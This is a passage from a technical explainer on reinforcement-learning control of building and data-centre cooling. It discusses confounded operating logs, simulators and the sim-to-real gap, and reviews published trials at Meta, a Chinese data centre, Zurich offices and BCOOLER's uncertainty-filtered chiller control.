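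score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. But its reliability depends on the list of expected changes, part of which came from the same confounded log. Changing one action at a time also leaves combinations untested.

To correct the fault, the team reduced the model's sensor inputs, keeping those that mattered for the prediction and dropping likely confounders. They also gave different groups of predictions their own inputs, since a water flow may depend on little more than its setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while energy use depends on almost every action. Scores on the sensitivity tests improved, and the team accepted that prediction error sometimes increased as a result.

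Even then the model did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team's last remedy was to train only on data from the learned controller and discard about ten times as much data from the existing controller. The learned controller had varied its actions, including some deliberate experiments, and the team thinks this made it easier to separate the effect of the pumps from everything else. The trials were too short to test any of the remedies separately.

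Training on this data is also no longer purely offline learning. A controller with a poor model had to run the plant to produce the better data, and that data came in slowly.

### A simulator with its valves the wrong way round

The hotel project did not have permission to experiment, so Ali and colleagues first built a simulator from the log and trained their policy in it. The simulator predicted what would follow a given state and valve position from the changes that had followed the seven most similar moments in the log. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use were negatively correlated in the simulator (−0.19). The correlation in the raw data was between 0.65 and 0.97, so the simulator had introduced the error.

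A lookup can go wrong because the existing controller rarely closed a valve in a hot room, so the log contains few such moments. The prediction is based on the closest matches, which are hot rooms with open valves and cool rooms with closed ones. On some units, the simulator reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves as if the valve had caused the heat. On most, moving the valve had no effect on the simulated room. In one training run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulator did not respond to the policy's actions.

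The team added a correction that forced predicted energy use to rise as the valve opened, which cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth of its previous value. They later dropped the simulator and trained directly on recorded transitions, which they call "the one teacher always correct about causality". This is true of a single transition, since the recorded result did follow the recorded action, but a value function fitted to thousands of transitions can still fail to separate the valve's effect from the weather's.

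Training directly on the records brought back the problem of the two water temperatures. When the team used their original algorithm without further protection, the policy's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's, and the value estimates got stuck at the software's limit.

### Staying close, or being pessimistic

One protection is to charge the policy for leaving the record. The hotel's second version subtracts a penalty from the policy's objective:

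β·((π(s) − a)/0.10)²

Here π(s) is the valve position that the new policy chooses, a is the position that the currently installed policy would choose, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the valve 10 percentage points from a adds a penalty of β, and moving it 30 points adds 9β. In the example above, any penalty of more than 20 for choosing 10°C would have kept the plant at 6°C, even if 10°C really had been slightly cheaper. If the records show only one water temperature, a policy that stays close to them saves nothing.

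Another approach is to make the estimates pessimistic. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare two widely used algorithms of this kind. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the data during training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates what the better recorded actions achieved and never evaluates actions outside the data.

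Value estimates can also be checked against the log. In one of the hotel runs, the algorithm's estimates for recorded actions were about −2 after 55,000 updates, while the returns that followed those actions were around −30. Slow learning caused the gap, rather than taking the maximum over estimated values, but the comparison reveals either problem. Ali and colleagues responded by training the estimates partly on the recorded returns. Their controller has run only in shadow mode, so there is no evidence yet of how well these protections work when it controls an occupied hotel.

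### Copying the existing controller first

Imitation learning starts by training a network to reproduce what the existing controller did, without using value estimates. A team from ETH Zurich and the Polytechnic University of Turin tried this in a 23-square-metre office near Zurich (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2025, *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*). Warm water in the ceiling heats the room slowly. The existing controller opened the valve fully below 21°C and closed it above 23°C, with extra rules for warming the room before work.

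The team trained the network on about 4,300 examples, recorded at five-minute intervals over fifteen days of operation in November 2023. The network learned to copy the valve positions, explaining about 97 per cent of their variation in data held back for testing. It then set the valve positions in the office for two weeks from 23 February 2024, and continued to learn during that time.

The team compared the results with those of three conventional controllers, run in a detailed simulation of the office with the same weather. The learned controller used 41 per cent less energy than the controller it had copied, and its temperature violations were 43 per cent lower. It used 38 per cent less energy than a version of that controller with a narrower band of 21 to 22°C, and its violations were 13 per cent lower. A PI loop, which is PID control without the derivative term, had 58 per cent fewer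 violations than the learned controller but used about 45 per cent more energy.

The simulation's total energy use was 37.4 kWh, close to the office's measured 37.9, so the large energy savings are unlikely to be a modelling error. Its temperatures were typically off by half a degree, which makes the 13 per cent difference in violations less certain. The paper calls the PI loop the least efficient controller, but its figures, taken literally, put the loop at about 54 kWh, below the rule-based controllers' 60 and 63. The PI loop also aimed for 22°C while the learned controller kept the room closer to 21°C, so part of the learned controller's advantage may come from the lower temperature.

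Silvestri and colleagues credit the improvement largely to learning in the live office, but their settings give some reason to doubt this. The algorithm updated the policy every 576 steps, with a very small step size each time. If these are control steps, it made one update every two days, or about seven in the whole trial. A smooth copy of an on/off controller may already behave better than the original because it can choose intermediate valve positions. Running the copy without further learning would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning in the office.

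A controller trained by imitation copies behaviour without the reasons for it. Between the sixth and seventh day, the valve stayed closed during working hours even though the room was below 21°C. The researchers think the network relied too much on the occupancy signal, as if the people in the room would heat it enough. The controller also moved the valve constantly, which could wear it out.

### Building in the physics

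A model can include known physical effects from the start. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) splits each room's predicted temperature into two parts. A neural network handles sunshine, time of day and other influences that are hard to express as equations. A short physical equation handles heating, cooling and the heat that passes through the walls, with coefficients whose signs are fixed so that more heating always gives a warmer prediction, whatever the training data contained. In a three-zone building, these models were 17 to 35 per cent more accurate than other physically consistent ones, and they also outperformed ordinary neural networks.

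A confounded log can make the effect of cooling look much too small even when the sign is correct. Wang proposes varying the controls deliberately for one to three days and fitting the effect to the resulting data. In the Phoenix simulation, this brought the share of time steps with the correct sign to 95 per cent. However, the method compared pairs of runs with identical weather and occupancy, which is impossible in a real building.

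Fixed signs are also less useful for a whole plant than for a room. Opening a cooling valve never warms a room, but colder tower water saves energy only in some conditions. Luo and colleagues therefore had to work out the expected changes for different conditions.

### A policy for server rooms

Zhan and colleagues combined several of these remedies in a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. They controlled the air side of two server rooms, each with 10 or 11 cooling units that blow air over coils of chilled water. Every five minutes, the policy sets each unit's fan speed f and valve opening o, up to 22 values per room. The training data spanned 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). The data covered a narrow range of operating conditions because the units had followed PID control as a group and operators had seldom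 changed the temperature settings.

The reward is a weighted sum with five terms:

r = r₀ − β₁·Σf³ − β₂·Σ ln(1 + exp(T_c − ρ_T)) − β₃·Σo − β₄·Σ ln(1 + exp(T_l − ρ_L))

The constant r₀ only keeps the reward positive. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of its full-speed power. T_c is the temperature in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air, and its limit ρ_T is 25°C. T_l is the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit, and its limit is ρ_L. The logarithm makes each penalty rise smoothly, from below 0.01 at five degrees under the limit to 0.69 at the limit and 2.1 at two degrees over. These penalties have no cap, unlike the hotel's comfort penalty. The team set each weight to one divided by the average size of its term in the data, which puts the terms on a similar scale.

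Their model represents the room as a graph whose nodes are sensors and cooling units. Links connect each sensor to neighbouring sensors and to the units that affect it. A graph neural network combines information along these links, so it does not have to learn the room's layout from limited data. The network condenses the state and action into shorter lists of numbers, z_s and z_a.

Two further networks work on these condensed values. The forward network F predicts the change over the next step, and the reverse network R starts from the end of the step and predicts the change back to its beginning. The two should cancel, so training penalises any remainder:

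mismatch = ‖F(z_s, z_a) + R(z_s + F(z_s, z_a), z_a)‖²

If F predicts a change of +0.3 and R predicts −0.1 for the way back, the mismatch is 0.2² = 0.04. Zhan and colleagues describe this as time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics stay the same when time runs backwards. In practice, heat flowing from a server into cold air does not obey that principle. The penalty is a weaker condition that only concerns whether the two networks agree about each step, and it does not force cooling to lower the temperature.

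The policy maximises the average over the data of three terms:

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch at (s, π(s))

The first term favours high value, the second keeps the policy near the recorded action a, and the third discourages actions for which the two networks disagree. The third term allows the second to be fairly weak, since the policy can leave the recorded actions as long as the model remains consistent. The team tuned the factor λ and found that moderate increases in it raised the savings.

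The data centre's operator would not tolerate violations of the temperature limit, so the team built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare the algorithms. They lowered the limit to 22°C and ran each method for six hours at low, medium and high load. CQL and CCA, an earlier algorithm for data-centre cooling, both exceeded the limit. CCA's failure is unsurprising because it normally learns by interacting with a simulator, and here it had only a fixed log and no protection against overestimated values. CQL does have that protection, which makes it pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, but it can still favour a warm aisle if the reward gives more weight to saving energy than to keeping the aisle cool.

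Zhan and colleagues' own policy stayed within the limit and was the most efficient at every load. Small differences between six-hour runs may be noise, though. When the team multiplied the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10, energy use per unit of server energy varied by one or two percentage points with no clear pattern.

### What the 14 to 21 per cent covers

In 2024 the policy ran in the data centre for more than 2,000 hours, first with four cooling units per room, then six, then all of them. Cold-aisle temperatures never exceeded their limit. The table gives the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

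| Period in 2024 | Controller | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | Existing | 4.3–4.4 | 6.0 |
| 7–9 May | Learned | 3.6–3.7 | 5.2 |
| 23–29 September | Learned | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 30 October – 1 November | Learned | – | 4.9 |
| 11–12 November | Learned | 3.4 | – |

The reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent come from these figures. The team chose periods with similar server loads and compared them all with the same baseline, 14 hours over two days in May. The best results, 20 and 21 per cent, come from runs about six months later. Outdoor weather affects a server room less than an office, but the chilled water temperature or the condition of the equipment may have changed in between.

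Two other comparisons make a real saving likely. In Room B, the policy controlled four units from 17 June to 1 July, and the existing controller ran them from 2 to 16 July. The units used less energy under the policy at every level of server load, but other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the difference. In the autumn, the team compared the hours before and after the policy took over all units. Server load stayed steady while the units' energy use fell clearly, which is harder to explain by the season.

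The bigger limitation is that the metric excludes the energy used by the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that supply water to the cooling units. It counts only the units' own electricity, mostly fan power, which the policy reduced by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly further. Zhan and colleagues found that the chilled-water pumps' speed and the temperature of the arriving water were stable around the takeover, but they did not report the power of the chillers or towers.

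With the policy controlling all units, the saving was about 6 kW in Room A and 7 kW in Room B, roughly 1 per cent of the servers' power. The paper puts cooling at 30 to 40 per cent of a typical large data centre's energy. If that holds at this site, the policy saved around 2 per cent of all cooling energy, although the paper's summary describes 14 to 21 per cent savings "in the DC cooling system". If the plant that supplies the water used 13 kW more, it would cancel the saving in both rooms, and the increase might be too small to notice in the speed of pumps that serve a much larger building. The company Global Data Solutions helped to fund the study and employs several of its authors, and Zhan and colleagues are recruiting for a start-up based on their work. An independent measurement of the whole cooling system would therefore be especially useful.

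## Learning in a simulated building

A controller can try warmer water in a simulated building without making anyone hot. According to *Counter-Dyna* (2026), methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the building need years or decades of data. Meta and several university teams therefore train their controllers in simulation, while Zhan and colleagues used records instead, partly because data centres lack reliable simulators. A policy trained in simulation fits the simulated building, and the real one may respond differently.

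### Heat balances, equipment curves and weather

A building simulator keeps an account of heat. Whatever flows into a room and does not flow out again raises its temperature. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, fitted four such models to an office near Zurich. The simplest is a single equation:

C·dT/dt = (Tₒ − T)/R₁ + (Tₙ − T)/R₂ + φ·S − Q

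T is the room's temperature, Tₒ is the outdoor temperature, and Tₙ is the temperature next door. S is the solar radiation, φ determines how much of it heats the room, and Q is the cooling power. The resistances R₁ and R₂ describe how well the walls resist heat flow. The capacity C, often called thermal mass, is the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. Engineers call this a resistance-capacitance (RC) model.

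Larger simulators apply the same principle to many more parts of the building. Google's Smart Buildings Control Suite divides each floor into a grid of small volumes and balances the heat each exchanges with its four neighbours and the ventilation system (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2025, *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*). Airflow is hard to calculate, so the simulator approximates it by randomly swapping air between volumes in the same zone.

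Equipment curves then turn heating and cooling into energy use. Guo, Fu and colleagues, in *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, calculate the electrical power of a small cooling unit from its airflow m, in kilograms a second:

P = a₀ + a₁·m + a₂·m² + a₃·m³ + 1008·m·(T − Tₛ)/COP

The first four terms give the fan's power use, and the last gives that of the chiller, which cools the air from the room's temperature T to the supply temperature Tₛ. COP, the coefficient of performance, is the heat removed per unit of electricity, and is 3 here. Cooling 0.2 kilograms of air a second by 10 degrees removes about 2 kW of heat, for which the chiller uses about 670 W of electricity. The simulator reads the weather from a file, which covers either a recorded period or a typical year.

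### Fitting the simulator to the building

Nobody knows a building's resistances and capacities exactly, so engineers adjust them until the simulation matches measurements. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues start the simulator from a recorded state, replay the commands the real building received, and average the temperature error over all zones and time steps. An optimisation program then tries thousands of parameter sets and keeps the one with the smallest error.

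The researchers calibrated a simulator of a two-storey building of about 8,700 square metres on data from two days in July 2023 and tested it on the third day. Its temperatures were off by 0.56°C on average over those 24 hours, compared with 1.62°C without calibration. But calibration exaggerated the heat exchange with the outside air, probably because this compensated for radiation, which the simulator leaves out. That compensation worked for three days in July but may not work in winter. The researchers also calibrated the simulator only against temperatures, although the reward includes energy cost and carbon emissions.

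A more detailed building model is not always more accurate. The most complex of the four Zurich models had the smallest error, 0.30°C, on the two weeks of data used for fitting, but on a later week a simpler model did slightly better, with an error of 0.59°C against 0.62°C. All four missed the late-afternoon temperature peaks, which probably came from appliances and lights that no sensor recorded.

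Training is a loop in which the policy reads the simulated sensors and chooses an action, the simulator calculates the next state and the reward, and the algorithm updates the policy. The Zurich team trained 30 candidate controllers with different settings and kept the best. Each candidate ran through the same 91-day summer 30 times, which is about seven and a half years of simulated operation.

### Detailed, lightweight and learned models

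EnergyPlus, developed by the US Department of Energy, is the usual simulator for detailed building physics. *A Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Building Energy Management* (2020) describes the standard procedure, which is to model the building, calibrate the model, train the policy in it and deploy the result. One project calibrated its model with three months of operating data. The procedure takes considerable effort and computing. Kerr and Howard's *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* mentions training runs of several days on detailed models, some of which needed computing clusters to tune.

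One technician configured Google's lightweight simulator from floor plans in less than three hours. The suite also includes a neural network with built-in physical limits, which predicted temperatures on an example day with an average error of 0.25°C. An ordinary recurrent network, trained for comparison, predicted that more cooling would warm the room, a known fault of models built from logs.

Guo, Fu and colleagues tested how such faults affect a controller. They used a detailed simulation of a single room in Chicago in place of the real building, and trained controllers in three models of it that needed less computing. They then ran each controller in the detailed simulation for a week. The errors in the table come from a test that repeatedly raised the fan speed from zero to full.

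| Training model | Average error | Largest error | Best controller's reward, compared with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC model | 2.4°C | 5.7°C | 7.4% better |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 1.6°C | 16.3°C | 14.4% better |
| Neural network | 2.6°C | 23.6°C | 11.4% better |
| The detailed simulation itself | – | – | 29.5% better |

Controllers trained in an imperfect model achieved at most half of the possible improvement. The two learned models produced the best individual controllers, but results varied so much between controllers that the average rewards were much lower. The models' largest errors occurred at low fan speeds. An earlier version of the decision-tree model had an error of only 0.94°C on a test day, yet it underestimated how hot the room became when the fan ran slowly. The controller trained in it turned the fan down while the room overheated. Training tends to find such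 faults because the controller earns a high reward when the model predicts a cool room for little energy.

### Two benchmarks

In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG agents in Google's suite on two simulated weeks in July. On those weeks, the SAC agent scored −119.2 and the DDPG agent −115.2, compared with −167.5 for the building's schedule. A score of zero would mean perfect comfort at no cost. Both agents also beat the schedule in two-week tests starting in August, September, October and November, although they had trained only on July weather.

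The schedule was easy to beat. When the researchers averaged the DDPG agent's actions over whole weeks, so that each setpoint stayed constant for seven days, the averaged setpoints still scored better than the schedule. Similarly, Li and Zhang found that constant minimum heating beat learned policies in Google's simulation. The agents were trained and tested in the same simulator, so their scores don't measure how well they would control a real building.

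LC-Opt, a benchmark from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, simulates liquid cooling (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025, *LC-Opt*). It extends a model of the cooling system at Frontier, a supercomputer that gives off 8 to 28 MW of heat according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The agents set the temperature and flow of the coolant in each cabinet, the valves that divide it between groups of servers, and the temperature of the water from the cooling towers. The table shows results for five cabinets and two towers, using the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

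| Controller | Time with servers at 20–40°C | Average tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned control of towers only | 79.2% | 246 kW |
| Learned coolant temperature and flow, no valves | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| Learned coolant temperature, flow and valves | 77.1% | 217 kW |
| Best learned control of everything | 95.6% | 207 kW |

Learned control of only part of the system could worsen the results, as the second and third rows show. The results also depended on the algorithm. With SAC instead of PPO, the best design kept the servers in range 84.3 per cent of the time and used 225 kW. Naug and colleagues also applied the best PPO design to larger systems without retraining it. With 25 cabinets it used about a fifth less tower power than the rules, but with 15 cabinets it used 2 per cent more.

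The team says the original model was validated against Frontier's cooling system. But they added the valves for groups of servers themselves, so that validation does not necessarily cover this part of the model, which the best result depends on. The fixed rules are also adapted, since ASHRAE did not write Guideline 36 for data centres.

### Meta's controller

Meta has taken a policy from simulation into working data centres. Most of its older sites cool the servers with outdoor air, which passes through filters and a misting chamber before fans push it into the server hall. The air has to stay between 18 and 30°C and between 13 and 80 per cent relative humidity. The learned controller sets one quantity, the airflow. Meta describes its training in five steps:

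1. Take a recorded state of the data centre, including the weather, the server load and the temperatures.
2. Sample possible airflow setpoints for that state.
3. Use a physics-based simulator to predict the next state and the reward for each one.
4. Keep the pairs of state and action with the best rewards.
5. Refit the policy, a neural network, to these pairs, so that it learns to choose similar actions in similar states.

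Suppose the recorded airflow was 100 units and the program also tries 90, 80 and 70. If fan power rises with the cube of the airflow, the four settings use 100, 73, 51 and 34 units of energy. If the simulator predicts that the air reaching the servers gets too warm only at 70, the pair with 80 enters the training set. Unlike the original log, this set contains actions that the existing controller never took. But the selection also favours the simulator's mistakes. If 80 would overheat the servers but the simulator predicts that it is safe, the policy learns to choose 80.

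In 2021 Meta let the policy control the airflow setpoint directly in one data-centre region. Over the next couple of years the region used on average 20 per cent less supply-fan energy and 4 per cent less water, and temperatures stayed within their limits. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so a 20 per cent cut in fan energy needs only about 7 per cent less air. The water saving is smaller because the site uses water only when the outdoor air is too hot or too dry.

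Both figures are hard to interpret because Meta did not publish the saving in kilowatt-hours, its share of the site's total cooling energy, or how the company estimated what the old controller would have used in the same weather. It also left out the reward formula, how far ahead the simulator predicts when scoring an action, and how often staff or a backup system had to take over. Meta has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, but its August 2026 account repeats the pilot's percentages and gives no results for the other sites (Meta, 2026). Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling instead.

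### Closing the gap to the real building

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulated and the real building respond to the same action. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the same problem in particle accelerators, gives two causes. The simulator may be wrong from the start, or the real system may change while the simulator stays the same. A building changes when, for example, a filter clogs, a tenant moves in, or someone adjusts a water temperature.

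Calibrating again with fresh data addresses both causes, at the price of new measurements. Engineers can also continue training the policy in the real building. A third remedy, domain randomisation, changes the simulator's parameters at the start of each training run, so that the policy has to perform well on average across many buildings:

maximise E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from a chosen range

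Here ξ is the set of parameters, such as insulation and heat-pump efficiency, and G is the return of policy π in a building with those parameters.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) trains a policy in a simulated heated zone while varying 25 of the zone's parameters. The policy is not given the parameters, but it has a memory, so it can adapt as the zone responds. In the standard zone, its cost was 8.7 per cent higher than that of a policy trained only there. In a zone with different properties, its cost was 51.4 per cent lower than that policy's, but 46.6 per cent higher than that of model predictive control with an exact model. The results come from a short training run, entirely in simulation.

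A narrow range of simulated buildings leaves the policy unprepared for a real one, and a very broad range makes training unstable, so Boitel and Zhang exclude physically implausible buildings. Mathematical guarantees are also scarce. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap after domain randomisation assume a finite number of possible actions, whereas a valve can take any position. Randomising parameters such as insulation also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator omits, such as radiation.

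### How accurate is accurate enough?

Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard of Columbia University tested this in a real house, and their laboratory described the test in *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025). They built four EnergyPlus models of the house with different insulation and air leakage, so their rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30 per cent. They trained an agent in each model, then had each agent heat the house. All four kept the temperature within 1°C of the setpoint, although they had learned different strategies.

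Feedback explains much of this. Suppose the model assumes that a house loses 200 W for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, so keeping it 20 degrees warmer takes 4 kW. If the true loss is 260 W per degree, it takes 5.2 kW. The agent can read the thermometer and heat more when the temperature drops, so the model's error mainly affects the energy bill.

Shifting heating to cheaper hours is different, because the agent has to act before it can measure the result. Suppose it switches the heating off for three expensive hours. A modelled house that stores 4 kWh per degree cools by about 2.8°C. If the real house stores 8 kWh per degree, it cools by only 1.4°C, and warming it by two degrees beforehand takes 16 kWh instead of 8. The agent may therefore preheat the house unnecessarily, or start too late to reach the target temperature. By the time the error shows up in the measured temperature,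 the cheap hours are over. The real house at Columbia had more thermal mass than the models, and the laboratory warns that model accuracy may matter more for this kind of task.

Thermal mass can matter even when the goal is only to hold a temperature. Kerr and Howard trained agents in four RC models and tested them on a detailed simulation of a commercial building. Only the agent trained in the most complex one learned an adequate strategy. The simpler models represented thermal mass so poorly that their agents left the building persistently too cold or too warm.

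### A summer in a Zurich office

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues trained a SAC controller in the RC model of the Zurich office, which had a test error of 0.59°C, and then let it run the real room in July and August 2023. Every five minutes, the controller set the valve that sends cool water through the ceiling, aiming to keep the room between 22 and 24°C during working hours.

In simulation, the controller used 12 to 51 per cent less energy than three sets of fixed rules, and about 29 per cent more than an ideal MPC with perfect knowledge of the building. In the office, it had 68 per cent fewer temperature violations than the best set of rules but used about the same amount of energy, whereas the simulation had predicted a saving of 15 per cent.

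The comparison is rough, partly because the fixed rules ran for only six days in late June. To allow for the weather, the team scaled each day's results by its outdoor temperature and sunshine, so violations on a day with twice the average sunshine counted half as much. Real rooms do not respond to the weather in such simple proportion. The team also left out days on which the controller lost its connection, and the existing controller took over, for two and a half hours or more.

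The plant itself changed during the trial. In July, the building's operators lowered the supply water temperature from 19 to 18°C, which raised the cooling power from about 600 to 750 W. The researchers trained a new controller and installed it a few days later. The first controller had used 9 per cent less cooling power on average than the rules, but the second used more. On 16 August, someone opened the door to a cooler room. The temperature fell sharply and the controller closed the valve, so feedback again made up for something the model had not predicted.

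### Rehearsing rare events

The main safety argument for simulation is that engineers can test events that are missing from the records, and a wrong decision damages nothing. They can simulate a chiller failure on the hottest day of the year or prepare a controller for a data centre that has not opened yet.

Meta (2022) tested its simulator on a rare event, the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when the temperature fell to −19°C. The team started the simulator from the conditions at midnight on 7 February, then supplied only the outdoor weather, the server load and two setpoints for the next 15 days. The simulator predicted the temperature of air entering the server hall with an average error of 0.3°C and reproduced the movements of the dampers that mix cold and warm air. On 24 randomly chosen dates in 2021, the average error was 0.7°C.

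This is good evidence that the simulator does not fail in extreme cold. But the existing controls held the air close to its setpoint throughout the storm, and the simulator received that setpoint, which made it easier to predict the air temperature with little error. The replay also used the site's actual airflow, so it did not test the lower airflows a learned policy might choose.

Equipment failures are harder to simulate than weather. Engineers fit equipment curves to normal operation, and a pump losing suction or a frozen damper no longer follows them. A training program also includes only the failures its designers imagined. They would have had to imagine, for example, staff mishandling the cooling towers before a frost, which is how the outage at CyrusOne's data centre began.

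Even a correctly simulated failure may have little influence on training. Suppose a chiller fails on one simulated day in 1,000, and handling the failure badly incurs a penalty equal to 50 days of energy use. Averaged over the 1,000 days, that penalty is equivalent to 5 per cent of energy use. A policy that handles the failure badly but saves 6 per cent every day therefore still scores better than one that handles it well and saves nothing. Designers can counter this by making failures more frequent in training or by imposing a hard limit.

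Simulated emergencies are therefore better for exposing bad policies than for certifying good ones. If a policy overheats the servers in a plausible simulated failure, engineers have found a fault without risking real equipment, but a policy that copes has passed a test that is only as good as the simulator's accuracy in conditions nobody has measured. Naug and colleagues plan to follow LC-Opt with tests on a small physical rig before moving to any real data centre. Shadow mode would come next, then control of a non-critical part of the plant. On the rig, engineers can switch off a pump and compare how fast the coolant warms with the simulator's prediction.

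## Choosing each action under uncertainty: the DeepMind, Google and Trane trials

Luo and colleagues had no simulator that reproduced their plants accurately, so their controller had to try every action on a working chiller plant. They therefore built much of the protection into how it chooses each action. The controller, called BCOOLER, chooses new settings every five minutes. It predicts the effect of thousands of possible settings, discards those that might break a limit, and picks the one that should use the least energy. The algorithm is similar to one Google had used in its data centres, but a commercial building has several chillers to coordinate and a load that changes with the number of people inside.

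### From sensor readings to 100,000 candidates

Each decision starts with the latest values of the 50 chosen sensor readings. If a reading is missing only briefly, the software uses an earlier value from the same sensor. Hand-written rules decide how many chillers to run, and the learned part of the controller chooses everything else. It has to finish within about a minute, before the readings go out of date.

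The program first lists candidate actions. Each candidate is a complete set of commands, which might include a chiller setpoint of 44°F, a tower setpoint of 68°F and two condenser pumps. The program samples each continuous setting at various distances from its present value, with small changes more common than large ones. The distances follow a log-uniform distribution, so a change of half a degree to one degree is as likely as a change of one to two degrees, or two to four.

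The program builds candidates one setting at a time and checks the action constraints as it goes. Suppose one chiller is running and a rule forbids more condenser pumps than chillers. The program then drops the options with two or three pumps before combining them with any water flow or tower temperature. This pruning typically leaves around 100,000 permitted candidates. If there are more, the program keeps each of the N candidates with a probability of 100,000/N. This can discard the best candidate, but one with nearly the same settings will probably remain.

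Some settings matter only during free cooling. The controller always outputs values for both modes, and the plant ignores those that do not apply.

### Ten predictions for every candidate

Ten neural networks evaluate each candidate action. Each network predicts 25 numbers: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and one value for each of the 24 readings that have observation constraints. This value is the highest the reading will reach in those 15 minutes if it has an upper limit, or the lowest if it has a lower limit. One decision takes about a million network evaluations, which is feasible because the networks are small, with 128 units in each hidden layer.

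The ten networks form an ensemble. They have the same structure and the same training data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. For each candidate a, the program calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions. The candidate survives if every constrained reading c with an upper limit u satisfies

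μ_c(a) + α·σ_c(a) ≤ u

Among the survivors, the controller normally chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

μ_E(a) + α·σ_E(a)

where E is the predicted power. The factor α, which sets how heavily disagreement counts, is 1. Disagreement counts against a candidate in both formulas, since it brings a reading closer to its limit and makes the power use look higher.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C), and the list contains only three candidates. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

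| Candidate | Highest water temperature | With margin | Power | With penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | 95 ± 2 kW | 97 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.5 ± 0.8°F | 45.3°F | 88 ± 3 kW | 91 kW | Rejected |
| C | 43.0 ± 0.4°F | 43.4°F | 104 ± 1 kW | 105 kW | Permitted, but uses more power |

Candidate B would use the least power, and its mean predicted temperature is half a degree below the limit. But the networks' predictions for B differ too much, so the controller rejects it and chooses A. If B's mean predictions were right, A uses 7 kW more than B would have.

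With a margin of one standard deviation, a candidate that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time if the prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Candidate A would break it about 0.4 per cent of the time, and B 27 per cent. The search also tends to favour candidates near the limit, because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce. Setting α = 1 therefore suits limits that the plant can occasionally exceed by a little, such as the observation constraints in these trials.

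### Fourteen experiments a day

If the controller always chose the action that currently looked best, its records would soon become as repetitive as those of a building run by fixed rules. In 5 per cent of its decisions it therefore explores. A full day has 288 decisions, so it explores about 14 times a day, for five minutes each time. Disagreement about power use now counts in a candidate's favour, because trying an uncertain action provides more information:

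score(a) = −μ_E(a) + α·σ_E(a)

The controller then draws a candidate at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

P(a) = exp(β·score(a)) / Σ exp(β·score(a′))

The sum runs over all surviving candidates. In the example, A scores −93 and C scores −103. With the published β of 0.01, the controller picks A about 52 per cent of the time and C about 48 per cent. It cannot pick B, because exploratory actions must pass the same filter as all others.

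A and C are almost equally likely to be drawn, even though C is expected to use 9 kW more. With 100,000 candidates, this formula would make exploration close to a random choice among the survivors, whereas Luo and colleagues describe it as trying an action that "looks promising". They also call β a temperature, and a temperature normally divides the score. Dividing by 0.01 instead would make the controller pick A practically every time. The two versions would produce very different experiments, and it is not entirely clear from the paper which one ran in the plants.

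The filter also limits what the controller can learn. While B is blocked, the controller cannot test whether it is safe. It can only try similar settings for which the networks' predictions agree more closely, such as a chiller setpoint between those of A and B. After the networks train on the results, their predictions for B may agree as well, and the filter will then permit it. The range of permitted actions can therefore widen step by step, without the controller ever having to try an action whose effects are highly uncertain.

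### What the disagreement measures

The filter depends on σ being large when the predictions are wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks. In several independent benchmarks, ensembles were more accurate than methods that approximate a full probability distribution over a network's weights, and better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The advantage shrinks when each network's uncertainty estimates are first adjusted to match its errors.

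BCOOLER uses a simpler method than the one that made ensembles popular. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained each network to predict both a value and how much the outcome typically varies around it. BCOOLER's networks predict only values, and the controller estimates uncertainty from the spread between their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested this simpler method, using five networks to predict the release years of songs. Intervals that should have contained 80 per cent of the true values contained only 20 per cent.

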